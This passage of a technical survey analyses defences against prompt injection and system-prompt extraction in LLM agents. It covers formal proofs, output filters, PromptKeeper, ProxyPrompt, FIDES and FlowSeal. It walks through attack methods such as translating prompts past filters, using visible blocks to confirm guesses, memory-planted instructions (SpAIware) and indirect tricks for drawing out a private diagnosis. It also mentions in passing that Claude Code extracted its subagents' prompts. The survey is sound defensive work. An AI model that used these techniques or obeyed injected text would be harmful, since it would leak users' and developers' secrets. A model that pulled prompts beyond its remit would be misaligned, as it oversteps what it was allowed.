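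| Private data | Injected message | Planned reply | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the approved reply | Denied | Sent | The approved reply, on time |
| Matches the approved reply | Sent | Denied | The approved reply, one step early |

The attacker gets the same words either way. Call Approval is therefore relatively secure against an observer who sees only the content and order of messages, which Dongol calls the event level. At the step level, where the observer also sees when each step happens, the early reply reveals that the private data matches. The leak is small unless an attacker can influence what Alice approves, in which case the attacker could use each reply to test a guess about the data.

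Dongol also adds CaMeL-style tags to the dual-LLM agent that answers an email using private notes. The software tags the notes and any answer the quarantined model computes from them as private, and the monitor blocks private values from being sent to the attacker. This agent is relatively secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because it never sends a reply, since even an honest answer is tagged as private. The agent still leaks if the attacker can see the content of blocked messages.

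A version called Tagged Branch has the same tags, but its plan sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the monitor allows them. The answer should depend only on the email, but an injection can make the quarantined model answer 1 if the notes contain a certain fact and 0 if they don't. The plan's message then tells the attacker whether the notes contain that fact. The reference agent never reveals this, so Tagged Branch is insecure even at the event level. CaMeL's strict mode, which Dongol did not model, is meant to stop this leak by also tagging values according to the conditions that led to them.

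### The fence theorem

A fence takes tools away from an agent when the agent reads untrusted content. In Leaky Summariser, a fence could remove the agent's ability to fetch web pages when it opens the email. The model might still try to fetch the attacker's page, but the monitor would deny the call, so the attacker would see nothing.

Dongol proves that a fence makes an agent relatively secure at the event level, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

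- The fence removes every tool that an injected instruction can call, no later than the first untrusted read.
- No later trusted input gives any of those tools back.
- Each injected instruction makes a single tool call, and the monitor's refusals are invisible to the attacker.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. What it tries to send may depend on any secret in its memory.

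The theorem covers runs that end. For an agent that runs in an endless loop, the model must also be unable to obey injections forever, or the plan might never advance.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent that receives the same email. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it without changing its own state, so the reference agent can wait. All other steps come from the plan, and both agents take them and get the same response from the monitor. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from each agent.

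The fence must be in place by the first untrusted read because the model can obey an instruction at any time after reading it. A processor fence can go just before the code that would leak, since that code is already in the program. An injection adds its own leaking call, so no later position is safe. Dongol shows this with plans that ask the monitor to lock the agent's sending tool at different points:

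| Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in memory |
| Lock before reading the email | Nothing |

A fence can also stop the agent from doing its job. If the fence removes the sending tool, the agent can't answer an email after reading it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs behind the same fence and can't answer either. A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent is still useful.

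One real attack targets agents connected to GitHub, which hosts software projects. Alice asks an agent to look at the open issues in her public project. An attacker has filed an issue that tells the agent to publish data from her private projects in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. In Dongol's model, a fence that removes the agent's ability to open pull requests stops this attack, but it also prevents the agent from proposing a fix for an issue, which may be what Alice wanted.

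An agent that handles a series of emails needs its tools restored for each one. Dongol shows that restoring them is safe if the agent starts a fresh session for each email, with no untrusted text from earlier ones. Long-term memory can carry such text into a new session. In a 2024 attack called SpAIware, a web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display images whose addresses carried the user's messages to the attacker. A fence can prevent this if it treats the memory as untrusted content and removes the image tool when the agent loads that memory.

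The condition that each injection makes a single call also matters. In another example, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its author. An injected program makes no calls but replaces the stored email text with the secret. The plan itself then sends the secret to the email's author, and the fence can't remove the sending tool without breaking the task. To prevent this, the software has to run injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes, and the fence has to block both their calls and their attempts to read more data.

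### When sending the whole PIN counts as secure

Relative security depends on whether some input to the reference agent would let an attacker tell two secrets apart, not on how much one input reveals. Suppose an agent's task is to read one guess at a four-digit PIN from an email and reply whether it is right, but an injection makes the agent send the PIN itself. The agent is still relatively secure, because for any two PINs, some guess makes the reference agent give different replies. If the PINs are 1234 and 5678, the guess 1234 does this.

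But the two agents leak very different amounts. A random PIN holds about 13.3 bits, and the real agent reveals all of them in one message. The other agent's reply to a single guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, because it is nearly always "no".

This agent fails Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, which requires a fixed rule that converts the attacker's actual input into an input for the reference agent without using the secrets. If the rule produces the guess 1234, the reference agent answers "no" whether the PIN is 5678 or 9012, while the real agent sends a different number in each case. The fence theorem satisfies the stricter version, so it doesn't have this problem.

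The event level can also miss leaks in the number of messages, because it compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between readings of untrusted content. Suppose an injection makes an agent fetch a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden one otherwise, and the plan then sends a completion message. The attacker sees two events if the secret is 0 and one if it isn't. The event level never compares these runs, so it misses the leak. The step level catches it, but compares only runs with the same number of steps, so it can miss leaks that the event level detects.

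Removing a tool can even make a secure agent insecure by this definition. Suppose the plan emails a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection also puts that secret in a web request. The web request reveals nothing new, so the agent is relatively secure. If the developer removes the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, and the same web request counts as a leak. Developers therefore have to recheck the whole agent after each change to its tools.

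Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked all the results, so mistakes in the proofs are unlikely. AI models helped write the proofs, but Isabelle's check doesn't depend on who wrote them. It is less certain that real products meet the proofs' assumptions. For example, the proofs don't cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker controls.

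The theory also excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. It excludes systems with several agents too. Claude Code is excluded for both reasons, so the theory can't be used to assess the case in which Claude Code extracted its subagents' prompts. It also doesn't give probabilities or limits in bits. A developer can use it to show that an injection doesn't let an attacker distinguish any new secrets, but not to work out how much of a user's notes a quarantined model's answers could reveal over a hundred queries.

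## How well do instructions, training and output filters protect a prompt?

Dongol's proofs don't cover ordinary chatbots. Most chatbot developers leave the system prompt in the model's context and try to stop the model from repeating it. They can tell the model to keep the prompt secret, check incoming or outgoing messages, or replace the prompt with a substitute that is useless to anyone who extracts it. The company that makes the model can also train it not to reveal the prompt.

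### Telling the model to keep quiet

Zheng and colleagues used JustAsk to test how well instructions protect a prompt on four models from late 2025 whose system prompts they knew. They ran each model with no defence, with a general instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a long description of known attacks and how to recognise and answer them. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the real prompt.

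| Model | No defence | "Do not reveal" | Description of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Mean | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the mean by 6%, and Grok accounts for well over half of that drop. Claude's score rose by 0.016, which is probably noise, since JustAsk's scores usually varied by more than that between repeats.

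Two unrelated system prompts would also score well above zero, so a mean of 0.587 doesn't mean that the attacker got 58.7% of the prompt. To interpret it, we would need to know what a model scores when it has never seen the prompt. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) measured this baseline with a different embedding model. Replies from a Llama model scored 73.2 out of 100 against the real prompts when it had no system prompt, and 91.0 when it had the prompt and no defence, so the attacks gained about 18 points over the baseline.

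Claude scored 0.507, so the floor must be lower for JustAsk's embedding model. If the floor is 0.5, the description of attacks removed 0.132 of the 0.219 above it, or 60%. If the floor is 0.3, the description removed 32%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers can still extract substantial information because every score stayed above 0.5, but a score above 0.5 doesn't show this unless the floor is known.

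*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) reports far better results for instructions. It tested models that are now old (GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Llama-3, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2) against three fixed attacks, which gave the model step-by-step directions, showed it examples of the desired answer, or placed the request between two harmless questions. With no defence, these attacks succeeded 29–99% of the time on the two OpenAI models. Adding a safety instruction cut this to zero on those two models, but the attacks still succeeded 65–75% of the time on Gemma-2.

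These figures have two problems. Das and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the similarity reaches 0.9, so extracting a good paraphrase of the prompt counts as complete protection. By that standard, the average extraction in JustAsk's test would fail even with no defence. The results with the instruction are also identical for all three attacks in each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. On one Falcon-3 dataset, for example, each attack succeeded exactly 78.70% of the time. Such close agreement is very unlikely to be chance, and the same attacks' results differ when there is no defence.

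Das and colleagues also tested a "sandwich", with safety instructions before and after the system prompt. With it, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded at most 5% of the time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tested a similar sandwich, placed around the user's message, against LeakAgent, an attack that adjusts its requests based on the replies. The whole prompt still appeared in the output 81% of the time on Llama 3.2 and 95% on Qwen 2.5, compared with 94% and 98% with no defence. The two tests used different models and wording, but LeakAgent's repeated adjustments probably explain much of the difference between their results.

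Better wording might help. *PSM* (2025) uses a language model to guide a search for a version of the prompt that leaks less without losing too much usefulness. The search doesn't need the target model's weights. But the target model can still fail to follow the new wording, and Fairoze and colleagues found that a sterner confidentiality policy can make a secret number easier to infer from ordinary answers.

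### Training the model to rank its instructions

An instruction works only if the model gives it more weight than the attacker's request. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed a training method for this, called the "instruction hierarchy". The developer trains the model on conversations in which a user's message or a tool's output contradicts the system prompt, and rewards the model for following the system prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions in this way.

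Such training settles conflicts between instructions, so it protects a prompt best when the prompt includes an instruction to keep it confidential. Without one, a user's request to see the prompt doesn't conflict with anything. GPT-4.1's results fit this explanation. On the dataset with the longest prompts, the step-by-step attack succeeded 80% of the time without a confidentiality instruction and never with one, at least by the strict standard that Das and colleagues used.

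The model also has to recognize that a request conflicts with the developer's instructions. Many of JustAsk's strategies avoid looking like an attempt to override the developer, for example by asking for a summary of the assistant's guidelines to use in documentation. A model that consistently ranks the developer above the user can still write that summary, because the request resembles a routine writing task.

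It is hard to say how much the training contributes. JustAsk needed the most effort against GPT-family models, but those models differ from the others in many ways besides this training. A proper test would attack the same model before and after the training, using the same prompts, and also measure how often it refuses harmless questions about what it can do. Only a company that trains models can run that test on its own products.

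### Searching the reply for the prompt

An output filter is software that compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks the reply if they are too alike, so it doesn't rely on the model to follow instructions. The simplest version looks for an exact copy of the prompt. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returns nothing if the reply and the prompt share any five consecutive tokens.

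Das and colleagues' filter looks in the output for the whole prompt or a long enough run of words from it. It kept the attack success rate at 5% or less in 40 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. But one attack on Llama-3 succeeded 32% of the time on a set of role-playing prompts. Since a success needed a similarity of 0.9, the model must have produced close copies of the prompts with enough small changes to break up the matching runs.

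All three of those attacks asked for the exact text, which is the easiest case for a filter. Suppose a prompt includes "Never offer a refund above 40 dollars" and the attacker asks for a French version. The model writes "N'accordez jamais de remboursement supérieur à 40 dollars". The two sentences share only "40 dollars", so the five-token filter lets the reply through, and the attacker translates it back. Paraphrasing or encoding the text works the same way.

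*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) tested the five-token filter against 193 requests from four earlier papers. Some of the requests used other languages or asked for encrypted output. The attacker could send all 193 and keep the reply that looked most complete. The filter protected only 42.80% of the prompts.

Filters can also block harmless replies. If a prompt tells an assistant to open with "How can I help you today?", that greeting copies more than five tokens of the prompt, which can be enough to trigger a filter. The developer can exempt the phrase or require a longer match, but requiring a longer match lets more real leaks through.

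Fuzzy filters compare meaning instead of words, usually by measuring the similarity between the embeddings of the reply and the prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested one whose embedding model was trained mainly on English text. It missed prompts that the target model had translated into French, because the translation's embedding was far from the original's. On a Mistral model, the attacks still reached a similarity of 80.2, compared with 73.5 when the model had no prompt. A multilingual embedding model would catch more translations, but it would still have trouble detecting one sentence of the prompt in a long, otherwise harmless reply, since one sentence barely changes the embedding of the whole reply.

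### What a block gives away

A filter that visibly blocks replies can confirm an attacker's guesses. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email assistant whose system prompt limited drafts to 100 words. Their filter blocked any reply that revealed the limit, so the attacker couldn't learn it by asking directly. Instead, the attacker could tell the model to repeat a sentence stating a limit, and try every number from 20 to 200. The model repeated most of the sentences, but when the number was close to 100, the filter detected a leak and the reply came back empty.

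This works because the filter's decision depends on the secret, so a more accurate filter makes the attack more precise. The same method would let an attacker check any five-token phrase against Zhang and colleagues' filter, since the model only has to repeat what the user typed.

Jiang and colleagues' defence, PromptKeeper, therefore never refuses. When it detects a leak, it discards the reply and has the model answer the same message again with a dummy system prompt of about the same length that contains only general advice. In the email test, the user saw the model repeat the sentence whatever number it contained.

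PromptKeeper detects leaks from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. If the reply has n tokens, it calculates

M = (1/n) × [log P(r₁) + log P(r₂) + … + log P(rₙ)]

where P(rᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token, given the system prompt, the user's message and the reply so far. A model that is copying its prompt is almost certain of each token. If every token has a probability of 0.98, M is about −0.02, and if every token has a probability of 0.5, it is −0.69. A translation of the prompt should also be more predictable to a model that has the prompt in front of it, so this test can catch leaks that share no words with the original.

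The software then compares M with two sets of reference values that the developer collects in advance, one from replies the model wrote with the prompt and one from replies it wrote without it. A setting called α fixes how often a reply that depends on the prompt may pass as one that doesn't.

In tests on two small open models, PromptKeeper reduced the similarity scores of hand-written attacks almost to the baseline, which is the score when the model has no prompt. On Llama, the score fell from 91.0 to 73.1, against a baseline of 73.2. PromptKeeper was less effective against output2prompt, which reconstructs a prompt from ordinary answers. Similarity fell from 90.9 to 85.0 on Llama (baseline 83.0) and from 91.5 to 86.8 on Mistral (baseline 83.5).

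The published description of the test is puzzling, however. Jiang and colleagues build their "leak" reference set from the model's replies to ordinary users and set α to 0.05. Taken literally, this means that 95% of such replies are replaced by answers from a model that has never seen the developer's instructions. That would ruin most products, yet they report that the model still followed its prompt well, as judged by GPT-4. The actual program may work differently from the description.

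Replacing the reply may not hide the detection completely either. If an assistant normally talks like a pirate, an attacker can tell from a sudden answer in plain English that something happened. Writing a second reply also takes time, which an attacker could measure. PromptKeeper's version for streamed replies avoids most of this delay by switching to the dummy prompt partway through.

### Watching the questions

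If a filter checks user messages before they reach the model and has no access to the system prompt, its refusals can't confirm guesses about the prompt, because they depend only on what the user typed. However, such a filter can detect only attempts to extract the prompt, not leaks in the model's output.

Simple filters on user messages are weak. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 look for suspicious messages and rewrite them. One message told the model to ignore its instructions and then spell-check them. GPT-3.5 removed the first part but left the second, which is still a request for the prompt. *Proxy Barrier* has a second model repeat the user's message word for word. If that model does something else, the message has probably hijacked it, and the software blocks the message. Its developers claim up to 98.8% effectiveness. But a polite question about what the assistant can do would pass,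 because the second model would simply repeat it.

AdvGuard, the monitor that *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* introduces, looks at a user's messages together. It works in three stages:

1. A small classifier scores each message and blocks the obvious attempts.
2. The software links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. People who chat normally tend to leave scattered messages or small groups, while somebody who keeps rewording the same request builds a large group. A statistical test picks out groups that are unusually large and closely linked.
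3. A neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups, to separate attackers from people who are, say, revising an essay. If it finds an attack, the software blocks the rest of the session.

AdvGuard detected 94–99.5% of LeakAgent's requests, compared with about 35% for Meta's PromptGuard and 71% for LLM Guard, an open-source tool. It wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary messages and added 33 ms per message on average. In these tests, one message in ten was an attack. If only one in 1,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1% would still produce about ten false alarms for every real attack.

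The second and third stages also start only when a group reaches 30 messages. JustAsk had 20 attempts per model and usually needed far fewer, so it would face only the classifier. The classifier caught at least 95% of attack messages in one experiment and 69% in another. The study's threat model does not cover attackers who spread requests over several accounts.

### Replacing the prompt itself

Another approach is to let the attacker succeed and make sure that the stolen text is worthless. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, look for a different prompt that makes the model behave in the same way. They start from random content and adjust it to minimise

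the sum, over a set of sample user messages u, of ℓ(s, s′, u)

where s is the original prompt, s′ is the replacement, and ℓ measures how much the model's answers to u differ between the two.

Pape and colleagues tried to hide a system prompt by replacing it with other tokens that have the same effect on the model, but found that replacing it with embeddings works better. A model normally looks up a vector for each token in a table before processing it. The developer can skip the table and feed in optimised vectors directly. These lie between the vectors of real tokens, so the model can follow them but they don't correspond to any text. In the hardest of three tests, an attacker who had both the model's weights and the optimised vectors recovered single words but nothing meaningful. Pape and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee that the prompt will stay hidden.

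ProxyPrompt adds a second goal. Zhuang and colleagues choose the replacement that minimises

(average difference from the original prompt's answers to normal questions) + (difference between the reply to an extraction request and a decoy)

The decoy in their experiments is "Stop stealing the prompts!" While optimising, they also append an instruction encouraging the model to reveal its prompt on request, because refusals would give them nothing to train on. They remove that instruction before deployment.

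The ProxyPrompt experiments covered 88 system prompts on each of three open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, for 264 combinations in total. ProxyPrompt protected 250 of them (94.70%), and the five-token filter, the next best defence, protected 113. All the experiments used special delimiters that help a model rank system text above user text, so the filter did poorly even with whatever protection those delimiters give.

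Zhuang and colleagues report that the proxy preserves usefulness, which they measure as the model's performance on a task with the proxy divided by its performance with the original prompt. They also report that ProxyPrompt still protects the prompt against adaptive attackers and in conversations of several turns. In their threat model, the attacker has no access to the model's weights and doesn't know what questions the prompt is meant to handle.

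A proxy hides the prompt's wording but is designed to keep its behaviour, so inversion from ordinary answers should work about as well as before. The method is also awkward for prompts that change often, because each edit to the protected text needs a new round of optimisation, although developers can add plain instructions alongside the proxy if they don't mind those leaking. The prompts that Zhuang and colleagues call long have 834 tokens, about a tenth as many as the official prompt for Claude Fable 5.2.

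### Which defence for which developer?

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tested five of these defences against the same two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, on four open models. With no defence, the whole prompt appeared in the output in 74–98% of cases. The table gives the corresponding ranges for the defences, where available.

| Defence | Protection | Cost in usefulness | Access needed |
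|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not reveal" | Mean similarity 0.676, from 0.719 | Small | The prompt |
| Description of attacks | Mean similarity 0.587, from 0.719 | Longer prompt, perhaps more refusals | The prompt |
| Sandwich | Whole prompt leaked in 37–95% of cases | Small | The prompt |
| Instruction hierarchy | Hard to separate from other training | Perhaps more refusals | Control of training |
| Output filter | 9–33% | Blocks replies that quote the prompt | The prompt and replies |
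| AdvGuard | 1–9% | Flags up to 3.4% of ordinary messages | Users' messages |
| PromptKeeper | 0–3% | Replaced replies ignore the prompt | Token probabilities, control of generation |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1–14% | Small, according to its developers | Model weights |
| ProxyPrompt | 94.70% of prompts protected | Small, according to its developers | Model weights |

The attacks adapted to the models' replies but were not designed to beat a particular defence. The models tested included GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The test prompts came from a popular public collection, so Qwen 2.5 may have reproduced some of them from its training data. That may explain why attacks on it apparently extracted the exact prompt in 14% of cases despite obfuscation, even though the obfuscated version should contain no readable copy.

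A developer who rents a closed model such as GPT or Claude can't use ProxyPrompt or prompt obfuscation unless the provider offers to run the optimisation, and usually can't get the probabilities that PromptKeeper needs. That leaves instructions, output filters and input monitors. A description of attacks is easy to add, and an input monitor is safer than an output filter because its refusals reveal nothing about the prompt. Somebody who runs an open model can use any of the defences that don't involve retraining, and a proxy is probably the best choice for a short, stable prompt whose wording is valuable.

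Even ProxyPrompt failed on 14 of 264 combinations. A shop could accept that failure rate for its sales instructions, but not for a database password, which should stay out of the context.

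## Which system designs limit how much can leak?

A model can't reveal a password it never receives. If the context is the same whatever the password is, the answers can't depend on the password, so the leakage I(S;Y) is zero. A cleverer request or a better decoder doesn't change this. Removing a secret from the context therefore protects it better than any defence that leaves it there.

### Moving secrets into server code

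Suppose a shop uses an LLM assistant to look up orders. In the developer's first version, the system prompt contains the password for the order database and a rule that the assistant may discuss an order only with the customer who placed it. The model writes the database queries itself. Anyone who extracts the prompt gets the password, and anyone who convinces the model that they are another customer can read that customer's orders.

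| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | In the system prompt | In the server's settings, which the model can't read |
| Customer's identity | Whatever the user tells the model | The account the user signed in to |
| Access rule | A sentence in the prompt | A check that the server runs on every request |
| What the model can request | Any database query | `get_order(order_number)` |
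| What the model receives | Anyone's orders | The customer's own order, or "not found" |

In the second version, the model supplies only an order number. The server uses the password, takes the customer's identity from the login, and returns the order only if it belongs to that customer. An attacker who extracts this prompt learns the name of a function. The server returns "not found" whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, because different messages would reveal which order numbers are real.

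The function must be able to do only what the customer is allowed to do. If it accepted a customer number as an argument, a user could get the model to fetch another customer's orders without seeing the password.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to everything an agent can do. The paper's software for running agents, also called L3M, creates an unforgeable token for each permission a person grants, and offers the model only the tools that its tokens cover. A malicious web page can change what the agent tries to do, but can't give it new permissions. But Eisenach and colleagues warn that limiting permissions doesn't keep data secret, because an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish.

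Tight permissions can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On 37 command-line tasks, L3M solved 41.7% within three attempts when the agent could run shell commands, but only 27.0% when the agent was restricted to tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance.

Developers can't remove data that the model has to read, such as an email it is summarising. The next best option is to control where that data can go.

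### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, May 2025) presents FIDES, which attaches two labels to every piece of data an agent handles. The secrecy label lists who may read the data, and the trust label records whether an outsider could have written it.

When the agent combines data, FIDES labels the result with the restrictions of every source. Suppose Alice's assistant reads a budget that Alice, Ben and Carla may see, and a contract that Alice, Carla and Dev may see. Only Alice and Carla may read anything the assistant writes using both documents. If either document is untrusted, the result is untrusted too.

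The conversation as a whole also has a label. A model can draw on any earlier token, and FIDES cannot trace which document influenced which sentence, so it gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything in the context. Reading one document can therefore restrict the rest of the conversation. Once the assistant has read the contract, a strict secrecy policy stops it from emailing Ben, even about something unrelated to the contract.

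Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. A policy can require that the conversation be trusted before the agent takes a consequential action, such as making a payment, and that every recipient of a message be allowed to read its contents.

FIDES adapts the dual-LLM pattern to keep one document from restricting the whole conversation. It hides a tool result in a variable only if the result would raise the conversation's label, and leaves other results visible to the planner (the model that chooses the next step). When the planner passes a variable to a tool, the software checks the label of the variable's contents separately.

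Sometimes the planner must know something about the hidden text. Suppose Alice says, "If any of my latest three emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar." FIDES can handle this as follows:

1. It fetches the emails and stores their text in a variable.
2. The planner has a separate model, which has no tools, check the emails for a meeting request and answer yes or no.
3. The software prevents the separate model from writing anything except those two answers, and the planner looks at the result.
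4. If the answer is yes, the planner has the separate model extract the details into a second variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool.

If the separate model can answer only yes or no, an instruction hidden in an email could make it answer wrongly, but the instruction itself can't reach the planner. The restriction also limits leaks, because a yes/no answer about a private document reveals at most one bit. FIDES includes the format of an answer in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes/no answer from a source whose free text it would block.

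These labels record the format but not the number of answers. When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps the broader format, so ten yes/no answers together are still labeled "yes/no", although they can contain ten bits. Fourteen such answers could reveal a four-digit PIN.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can work out from the sequence of tools an agent calls, or from timing and message length. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean banning every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything secret.

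FIDES also treats the system prompt as public by default. A developer could label the prompt secret, but then every conversation would be labeled secret from its first token. FIDES is therefore much better suited to protecting a user's files than a developer's instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public collection of 97 tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. An agent with no checks carried out 152 of the attackers' injected instructions. FIDES carried out none, excluding three cases that the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack.

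| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Label checks, no variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent 84%. Some of the loss is intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the agent without variables was 16 percentage points, up from 8.

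These results are from 2025 and use models that are now old. They also provide little evidence about secrecy, because the attacks tested whether outsiders could control the agent, FIDES used only trust labels to decide which data to hide, and the researchers left out the fixed-format answers. The trust labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, and nobody who deploys a real agent has a list of the fields that attacks will use.

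### How often must a person step in?

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like the one above are unfair to label tracking. Real products rarely let an unprotected agent take consequential actions without the user's approval, and the usual task scores don't count the user's work in approving them. An agent that tracks labels needs approval only when an action would break the policy.

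The researchers therefore counted approvals. They ran AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and included their own agent, Prudentia, which builds on FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without any approval, and the total number of approvals across all the tasks it completed.

| Agent | Completed without approval | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 24.3% | 48.2 |
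| Label checks, no variables | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, labels increase an agent's autonomy. Prudentia improves on FIDES by telling the planner what the policies and labels are, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. The planner must also give a justification before it opens a variable. On the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

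Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks a malicious instruction in the email, that one endorsement allows the agent to follow it.

The researchers decided against a similar shortcut for secrecy because whether an agent should release private information depends on the recipient and the situation. They prefer to have the user approve each message, so the savings in the table come mainly from trust labels.

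Their policy also has a large exception. An agent may send data only to permitted readers, unless the conversation is trusted. An agent that has read nothing untrusted can therefore send a private file to the wrong person by mistake without asking anyone, because the policy guards only against outsiders' instructions.

Counting approvals also assumes that people give them carefully. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. L3M has a second model discuss each risky call with the agent before involving a person, and in tests only 2.4% of the reviewed calls would have gone to a person. But the second model can miss private data in a request that otherwise looks fine, so L3M may reduce interruptions without preventing leaks.

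### SPA: labels that outlast a query

Labels are little use if an agent loses them when it saves something to memory. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. An attacker has put their own bank account number in the invoice. On Tuesday the user says, "Pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." If the saved details have no label, the agent has no reason to distrust the account number. Similarly, the agent could leak a private salary that it saved without a label.

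SPA, which appeared in August 2026, saves each result with its labels. On later queries, the planner receives only a description of the saved result, such as its format and purpose. The software retrieves the value, with its original labels, only when it carries out the plan.

Before any tool runs, the planner writes one complete plan for each query, using six simple kinds of step. Software then checks every path through the plan, including indirect flows, so it would reject the program that reveals in one digit whether private notes mention a merger. Variables created inside a branch disappear when the branch ends, which prevents the leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL.

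The check happens before the plan runs, so a rejection can't reveal what the agent would have found. A plan can still fail partway, for instance if a tool returns badly formatted data, and that failure could depend on a secret.

In SPA, the separate model's output keeps the labels of everything the model read, even if that output is a short answer such as yes or no. This makes the secrecy rule much stricter than the one in FIDES, but it would also stop a calendar assistant from telling an outsider when its user is free.

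In Girrens and Wang's tests with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, turning on the label checks cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several queries, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks added little security in these tests, reducing successful attacks from four of 949 to none. Few attacks succeeded even without the checks because the planner wrote the plan without access to the malicious text.

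Most of the rejected plans broke a trust rule by using data from an untrusted tool in a sensitive action. Girrens and Wang don't report how many plans secrecy labels alone would reject, and that number could be much smaller. They acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory.

### FlowSeal: a language model approves the release

A useful assistant needs some form of declassification, so something has to decide which releases are acceptable. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system in which another language model makes part of that decision.

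The researchers first showed why the agent shouldn't decide what to disclose. In their main example, an agent knows Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and his ex-wife, Emily, wants to find it out. The agent's prompt tells it to check who is writing and get Mark's consent whenever someone requests information. Emily can avoid making a recognisable request by inviting the agent to fill in its part of a shared page, or by asking it to tidy a list that mixes true and false records. If the agent refuses to delete some entries, she learns which ones are true. She can also make the request through one channel and collect the answer through another. These methods leaked 44–76% of the protected items, compared with 2–3% for the attacks the prompt was designed to resist.

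FlowSeal puts a program between the agent and its tools. The program labels records by where they came from and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. Fixed rules determine how protected the destination is and whether labelled data may have influenced the output. If so, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records and judges whether it reveals them. This model never receives the conversation, so Emily can't send it arguments directly.

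Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of protected items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, while the best of the other defences completed 75.9%. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the list-tidying attack leaked 34.7% of items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal.

Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach a less protected destination except through the controlled release step, so even a thoroughly misled agent can't skip the check. But the proof doesn't show that the separate model's decisions are correct. If that model wrongly approved one disclosure in 100, and its mistakes were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

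An attacker can still influence the checker indirectly, since the request shapes the output the checker reads. A comparison of meaning would probably also miss signals like those Fairoze and colleagues found, where a reply's length or choice of random numbers depended on a secret. The checker's verdict also depends on the protected record, so if Emily can tell when FlowSeal has blocked a message, she may be able to test guesses about the diagnosis, much as Jiang and colleagues used a filter to confirm a hidden word limit.

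FlowSeal therefore guarantees that a check takes place, but it sets no upper limit in bits on how much gets through. That amount is known only from measurements, which exclude prompt injection and side channels. Shim and colleagues leave those to other defences.

### Leak budgets

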